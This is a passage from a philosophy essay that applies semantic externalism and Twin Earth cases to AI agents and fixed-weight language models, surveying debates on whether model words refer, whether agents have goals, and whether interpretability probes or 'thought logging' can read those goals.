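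Philosophers have rejected each of the three. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria deny that Peter is rational, because they think rationality can depend partly on luck. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye deny that rational people can always avoid simple fallacies by reflection. They compare Peter to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs, without realising that the speaker has started talking about a man named Rudolph. It is reasonable to assume that a name keeps the same reference throughout an argument.

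Boghossian replies that such an assumption does not always excuse a mistake. He mentions a television pundit who said he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit presumably assumed he was being consistent, but he should have noticed that he was not. One could answer that the pundit only had to think harder, whereas Peter needs new information. Boghossian thinks this answer takes for granted what is at issue, which is whether two concepts can differ without the thinker being able to tell.

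Burge and de Sá Pereira deny that Peter commits a fallacy, and on both accounts his mistake is one of fact. Burge holds that preservative memory keeps the content of "water" the same throughout the argument. De Sá Pereira holds that everything in the argument is about XYZ, so the reasoning is valid, but the premise about the old lake is false.

Now suppose that the agent, ten years after its move, makes the following plan:

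- Goal, adopted on Earth: have 500 litres of water in the tank.
- Belief, from today's gauge: the tank holds 200 litres of water.
- Belief, from experience with the new lake: the pump adds 50 litres of water an hour.
- Conclusion: running the pump for six hours will achieve the goal.

The arithmetic is right, and after six hours the gauge will read 500 litres. Whether the plan works depends on what "water" stands for in each line.

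| Goal is about | Beliefs are about | Are the beliefs true? | Does the conclusion follow? | Is the goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | XYZ | Yes | No | No |
| XYZ | XYZ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H2O | H2O | No | Yes | No |
| Either liquid | Either liquid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is Boghossian's worry applied to a goal. The agent has no false beliefs about its tank or pump, yet it ends up with 500 litres of XYZ and no H2O. The second row is the presentist reading. The third follows from Burge's view if the goal's content carries over to the rest of the plan.

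But Jessica Brown has objected that, on Burge's view, the content of the whole argument would depend on which premise Peter thought of first. Likewise, if the agent began with its goal, "water" would stand for H2O throughout and the plan would fail, but if it began by looking at the gauge, "water" would stand for XYZ throughout and the plan would succeed. It is hard to believe that whether six hours of pumping succeeds depends on whether the agent checked its instructions or its gauge first.

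Robert Stalnaker has suggested another way to describe such cases. In one example, John sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another, with something hiding the middle, and takes them to be parts of a single ship. He reasons that this ship is an aircraft carrier and this ship is British, so there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker says that John is tacitly presupposing that the two ships are one. If we add this as a premise, his reasoning is valid and his only mistake is factual. In the agent's case, the missing premise would be that XYZ is water.

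Boghossian objects that Peter could not understand this premise without a lot of instruction, because he does not know that he has two concepts. Crediting him with it would be like saying that someone who gives an incomplete proof presupposes a theorem they have never heard of. But the agent's plan needs only a simpler assumption, that it is pumping the same liquid today as when it adopted the goal. The agent can understand that without having separate words for the two liquids. If it would abandon the plan on learning that the assumption was false, the plan seems to have relied on it.

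The agent could even check the assumption if it had brought a sealed jar of liquid from the old lake and had a laboratory to compare it with the liquid in the tank. It would learn that the liquids were different, but not whether its goal was now for the one in the jar or the one in the tank.

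## Artificial systems with fixed weights

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is close to a wholly fixed system. It is a neural network trained to predict text, and its developers normally stop changing it before they release it to the public. People may then use it for years while the world changes.

### What stays fixed

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain neural networks with an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives people credit scores. It has ten layers of 128 units, or neurons, and about 150,000 connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. During training, the program scores millions of old cases. Each time, it adjusts its weights slightly to bring its score closer to the one a human assessor gave. With different training data, the same network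 could have learned to guess people's favourite films. A language model learns in a similar way, mostly by predicting the next word of a text.

Once training stops, a network's weights stay the same, but its activity still varies with the input. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with the distinction between lasting attitudes and current ones. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and a network would store a lasting belief like this in its weights. A judgment made in the moment corresponds to the network's current activity.

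A model with nothing added comes close to the wholly fixed system. Every conversation starts from the same weights, unchanged by earlier ones. But the model processes the whole exchange so far each time it produces a word, so it has a sort of memory that lasts until the conversation ends.

An AI agent is usually a model plus software that lets it use tools and keep notes. If the notes carry over from day to day, the agent has a fixed program with a growing memory. Its tools and users may change, but they are part of its surroundings. If the developers train the model further, its weights change, and the system is no longer the same inside in either sense.

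### Do a model's words refer?

A model's words can change what they refer to only if they refer to something in the first place. Many people doubt that they do, because a model trained only on text has never seen or touched the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might imitate their talk about coconuts perfectly, but Bender and Koller argued that it would not know what "coconut" meant.

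Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, reply that reference doesn't require this kind of contact. They imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, and the only thing Luke has read about Peano is a one-sentence article containing the mistake. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has still said something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano because it belongs to a history of use that leads back to him.

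A model trained on the same article would also have got the word from people who used it to refer to Peano. The strings of letters in its input have histories, and a word's history can fix its reference even if the user doesn't know that history. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If he learned to discuss Peano this way, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano.

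Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to our speech community, and whether it can intend to use a word as others do, a minimal intention that even small children have. Izzy's story can't settle this, because he is human and we readily credit him with intentions that we might deny to a model.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply, Ostertag objects that a word's history cannot determine its reference by itself. Untreated syphilis can help explain why John developed paresis when two other people did not, if only John had it. Similarly, the history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since only H2O appears in that history. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present every time people dealt with H2O. Ordinary speakers' deference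 to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because chemists use the word in different ways. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a flask will accept ordinary water, but may mean something more exact by "water" in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes, the lighter and heavier forms of an element.

This is close to the *qua* problem, and it is a good objection to the claim that history alone fixes reference. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models inherit reference from people. Something must already make the word "water" refer to H2O when people use it. If a model can inherit that reference, the problem does not have to be solved again for the model.

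Whether a model can inherit a word's reference is harder to say. As Ostertag points out, Kripke's chain depends on the intentions of the people who learn the name. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference does not depend on deferring to other people's usage, but doubts either condition holds.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words still refer. Like Devitt, Koch holds that people need the right intention only when they first learn a name, and that they keep its reference afterwards unless they decide to use it differently. The intention connects their use of the name to other people's. Koch thinks training makes this connection for a model, because it makes the model use words as the texts use them. Kripke included the intention requirement to exclude cases where someone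 deliberately gives a name a new use, such as calling an aardvark Napoleon, and a model trained to follow existing use won't do this.

Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds and adapts Evans's theory of dominant sources. The information a model associates with a name would roughly be its data about which words tend to appear near that name. The name would then refer to whatever was the dominant source of the human writers' information.

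### Designers and readers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that Koch misunderstands training. It claims that internet posts give a model only data about which words are likely to follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT's answers mostly repeat what people have published about such systems. The comparison with counting is also unconvincing. Someone could count every "and" without learning anything about the books' subjects, but what a model learns about "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano, and so indirectly on Peano himself.

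The paper itself proposes that a model's words refer because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth about the temperature when it works as its makers designed it to. Similarly, suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel". The name refers to just one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. However, designers have never heard of most of the people their model mentions. They could intend it to use each name as the training texts do, but then the texts would have to supply the reference, as they do on Koch's account.

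In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy give an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They allow that a causal account of reference may suit names and words for natural kinds, but ask what the history of "democracy" or "love" could lead back to. Words such as "here" and "us" also require a speaker who is somewhere and has certain people in mind, and it is unclear where a language model is when it produces the word "here".

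Their more basic objection is that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is in what happens in the reader's mind. A model's sentence about Peano can be true or false only in relation to how people understand it.

Baggio and Murphy ask whether anything of philosophical interest would follow if a model learned fluent English from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell sentences. They think the answer is obvious. But an externalist could agree that this model's words would not refer, because the trails have no history of use. Their point about "here" is stronger, and it applies to goals. An agent can have the goal of cleaning the lake *here* only if it has a location. A model on its own arguably has none, but an agent that controls a pump beside a particular lake more plausibly does.

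### Real duplicates

Putnam had to imagine duplicates with different pasts, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy it exactly. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses this fact to argue against the view that only chatbots' words refer, because only chatbots have learned from people's responses to them. Suppose developers give a model this extra training, but it already performs so well that none of its weights change. The trained model is identical to the original, yet on this view only the trained model's words refer. Someone who downloaded a copy of either one could not tell by examining it whether, on this view, its words refer.

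Søgaard finds this absurd. It is awkward for a view on which the difference in meaning depends on training that changed nothing. But it does not refute externalism in general, since externalists already accept that the Oscars can be internally identical and mean different things.

Søgaard also thinks that a causal history is too easy to acquire to be enough for reference. A model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would still be causally connected to its texts. Søgaard therefore prefers a combined view, on which a model's internal picture of the world and its external history both help give its words reference.

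### Unfamiliar rules

Most of these arguments begin with theories about human speakers. In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever tried to adapt such theories to AI by removing details that apply only to humans, and Koch uses the same method to adapt Evans. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider the more radical possibility that the rules that fix an AI system's content are unlike those for human languages.

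Cappelen and Dever's view that the rules for human languages are contingent allows for this. They also argue that our usual ways of interpreting a stranger may fail with AI systems. Those methods depend on finding beliefs, desires and rational action, and Cappelen and Dever suspect that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs.

The contents could be unfamiliar too. Suppose researchers ask a data-mining system why people in a community are dying younger, and it picks out a factor that shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. We might have no word for this factor, and it might not fit any of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence". Even if the system's output looks like an English sentence, it may not mean what that sentence means in English. Cappelen and Dever claim only that this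 is possible. They think we could still communicate with such a system, perhaps by finding rough equivalents among our own contents or by learning to use its contents ourselves.

They do not apply this to a system that is moved, where it could make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent's word "water" refers to whatever its current users would accept as water. Giving the agent to new users could then change its goal overnight, with no slow switching. Such a rule seems unlikely to apply to a model trained entirely on human writing, since the model took its words from people. It is more likely to apply to a system that developed its own signals.

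### Looking for goals

An AI agent's goal can change only if it has one. The best argument that it does comes from how we explain behaviour. Chalmers discusses the usual link between desire and action, and by that standard a chess program that makes a move because it calculates that the move will win seems to want to win. Some will object that only something with a mind can have desires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using "goal" in a broader sense, in which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. In that sense AI agents certainly have goals, whether or not they have minds.

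Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that there is an objective way to measure a system's goals. They criticise a proposal by Matt MacDermott and colleagues that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is pursuing that goal. If a mouse in a maze keeps heading for the cheese, we can predict its turns by supposing that it wants cheese. But the same turns may fit wanting this piece or any piece, and wanting to eat the cheese now or just to claim it. Similarly, the way the agent with the tank pumps fits both a goal for H2O and a goal for XYZ.

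Inspecting a system's weights may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other networks to tell from the weights alone which task each had learned. These did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the networks they used for the test could be at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is not evidence for externalism, which makes the opposite claim, that a single set of weights could serve different goals in different surroundings.

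They argue for externalism with examples instead. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, even if she doesn't know it. They conclude that a goal "is in part defined by the external environment".

These examples show that an agent may not know the best description of its goal. To show that its surroundings help determine the goal, we would need to compare it with an internally identical agent in different surroundings. Suppose a second mouse, identical inside to the first, learned in a maze where the food was always an imitation that no mouse could tell from cheese. An externalist could say that the first mouse wants cheese and the second wants the imitation, while an internalist could say that both want food with a certain look and taste. The mice's behavior in their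 mazes cannot settle which answer is right.

### Reading goals from the inside

AI safety researchers want to know a system's goals before it acts on them. Chalmers proposes that they work towards "thought logging", which would produce a running list of what an AI system believes and wants. Externalism makes this harder, because if the content of a system's states depends partly on its surroundings, even a complete record of its weights and activity is not enough to produce the list.

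Chalmers suggests several ways to avoid the problem. Researchers could take facts about the surroundings into account, although they may not know in advance which facts matter. They could record only narrow content. Or they could use facts about the surroundings when they are available, and otherwise replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers thinks such a description would usually explain the system's behaviour about as well.

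The description would probably predict the agent's behavior, but it could be misleading about whether the agent had succeeded. Suppose the agent's log records its goal as having the clear liquid around here in its tank. On the morning after the move, the log will show a tank of XYZ as a success. That would be right for Joe, who wanted whatever was in the local lake. If the agent still wants H2O, the log has the wrong goal, even though that goal predicts every movement of the pump.

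Existing methods for interpreting networks already rely on facts about the surroundings. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained simple programs, called probes, to predict the positions of the pieces from the network's activity, which required knowing where the pieces really were. When they altered the network's activity to indicate a white piece in place of a black one, its moves changed accordingly.

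Engineers on Earth could similarly train a probe to detect when the agent is thinking about water. After the move, the probe would still report "water" whenever the agent looked at its lake, but it could not show whether the agent was thinking about H2O or XYZ. Chalmers adds that probes work for states like beliefs, but it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

### A model from before 1913

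Suppose developers train a model only on text from before 1913, fix its weights, and release it in 2026. In nearly all of that text, a "computer" is a person who does calculations for a living. Machines later took over that work, and people began calling the machines "computers". No discovery about human computers prompted this, so it is a change in usage, like the doctors' decision to extend "arthritis" for convenience.

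A harbour master now asks the model to have a computer check the tide tables by Friday. The table shows what would achieve the goal the model adopts, according to each account. The philosophers in this debate do not discuss such a case, so the answers apply their accounts but are not conclusions they draw themselves.

| What fixes the reference of "computer" | Bare model | Agent that keeps notes |
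|---|---|---|
| Use in the training text, as on Koch's account | People | People, unless it starts to use the word differently |
| The dominant source of its information | People | Machines, if they become the main source |
| Usage in the community it now serves | Machines | Machines |
| Its designers' intentions | Depends on what they built it for | Depends on what they built it for |
| Its own intentions, if it has none | Nothing | Nothing |

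If the training text fixes the reference, the agent achieves its goal by hiring a retired maths teacher to check the tables, but not by running a program, even though the program would satisfy the harbour master.

But Koch also thinks that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a user who mentions it. Since most models do not learn from their conversations, the reference would last only for that conversation. "Computer" might therefore refer to machines while the model is talking to the harbour master, and to people again in its next conversation. It is unclear whether this applies to a word the model already has, because the model may be misunderstanding the harbour master rather than borrowing his word.

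A user could explain that a computer is the grey box on his desk. An agent with memory could record this and retrieve it the next day. If it went on to store many facts about such boxes, those boxes could become the dominant source of its information about "computers". A model without memory between conversations would need the same explanation each time, so its dominant source would never change.

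Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to a speech community. This model might belong to the community that wrote its texts, the one that uses it now, or both. If only current usage counts, the word refers to machines from the day of the release, although nothing inside the model has changed. The same could be true of Ruth's word "arthritis", but Ruth lived among the people who changed its use.

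If designers' intentions determine what a system's words refer to, identical copies could have different goals. Suppose the developers built one copy for historians to ask about the world of 1912. Its word "computer" refers to people, and "George V" is the correct answer when someone asks who the British king is. If they built the other copy as an office assistant, its word "computer" presumably refers to machines, and the same answer about the king is false. On Baggio and Murphy's view, neither copy's words refer by themselves, and a historian and a harbour master could understand the same sentence differently.

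The word "water" raises another problem. In 1931 Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered a heavier form of hydrogen. Water made with it, called heavy water, looks like ordinary water but is about a tenth denser. Suppose the model from before 1913 has the goal of keeping water in a tank, and someone fills the tank with heavy water. Has the goal been met?

On Koch's account, if the word "water" already included or excluded heavy water in 1912, the model would inherit that answer. If earlier usage left the question open, Field's account implies that the tank neither satisfies nor fails the goal. Jackman could let later usage decide, if the model still belongs to the practice that produced it. But chemists still treat heavy water as water for some purposes and not for others, so later usage may not give a single answer.

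Asking the model would not settle the question either. Chalmers notes that current AI systems' verdicts sometimes depend on the prompt. Given a description of heavy water, the model might call it water in one conversation and deny that it is water in the next, with the same weights.
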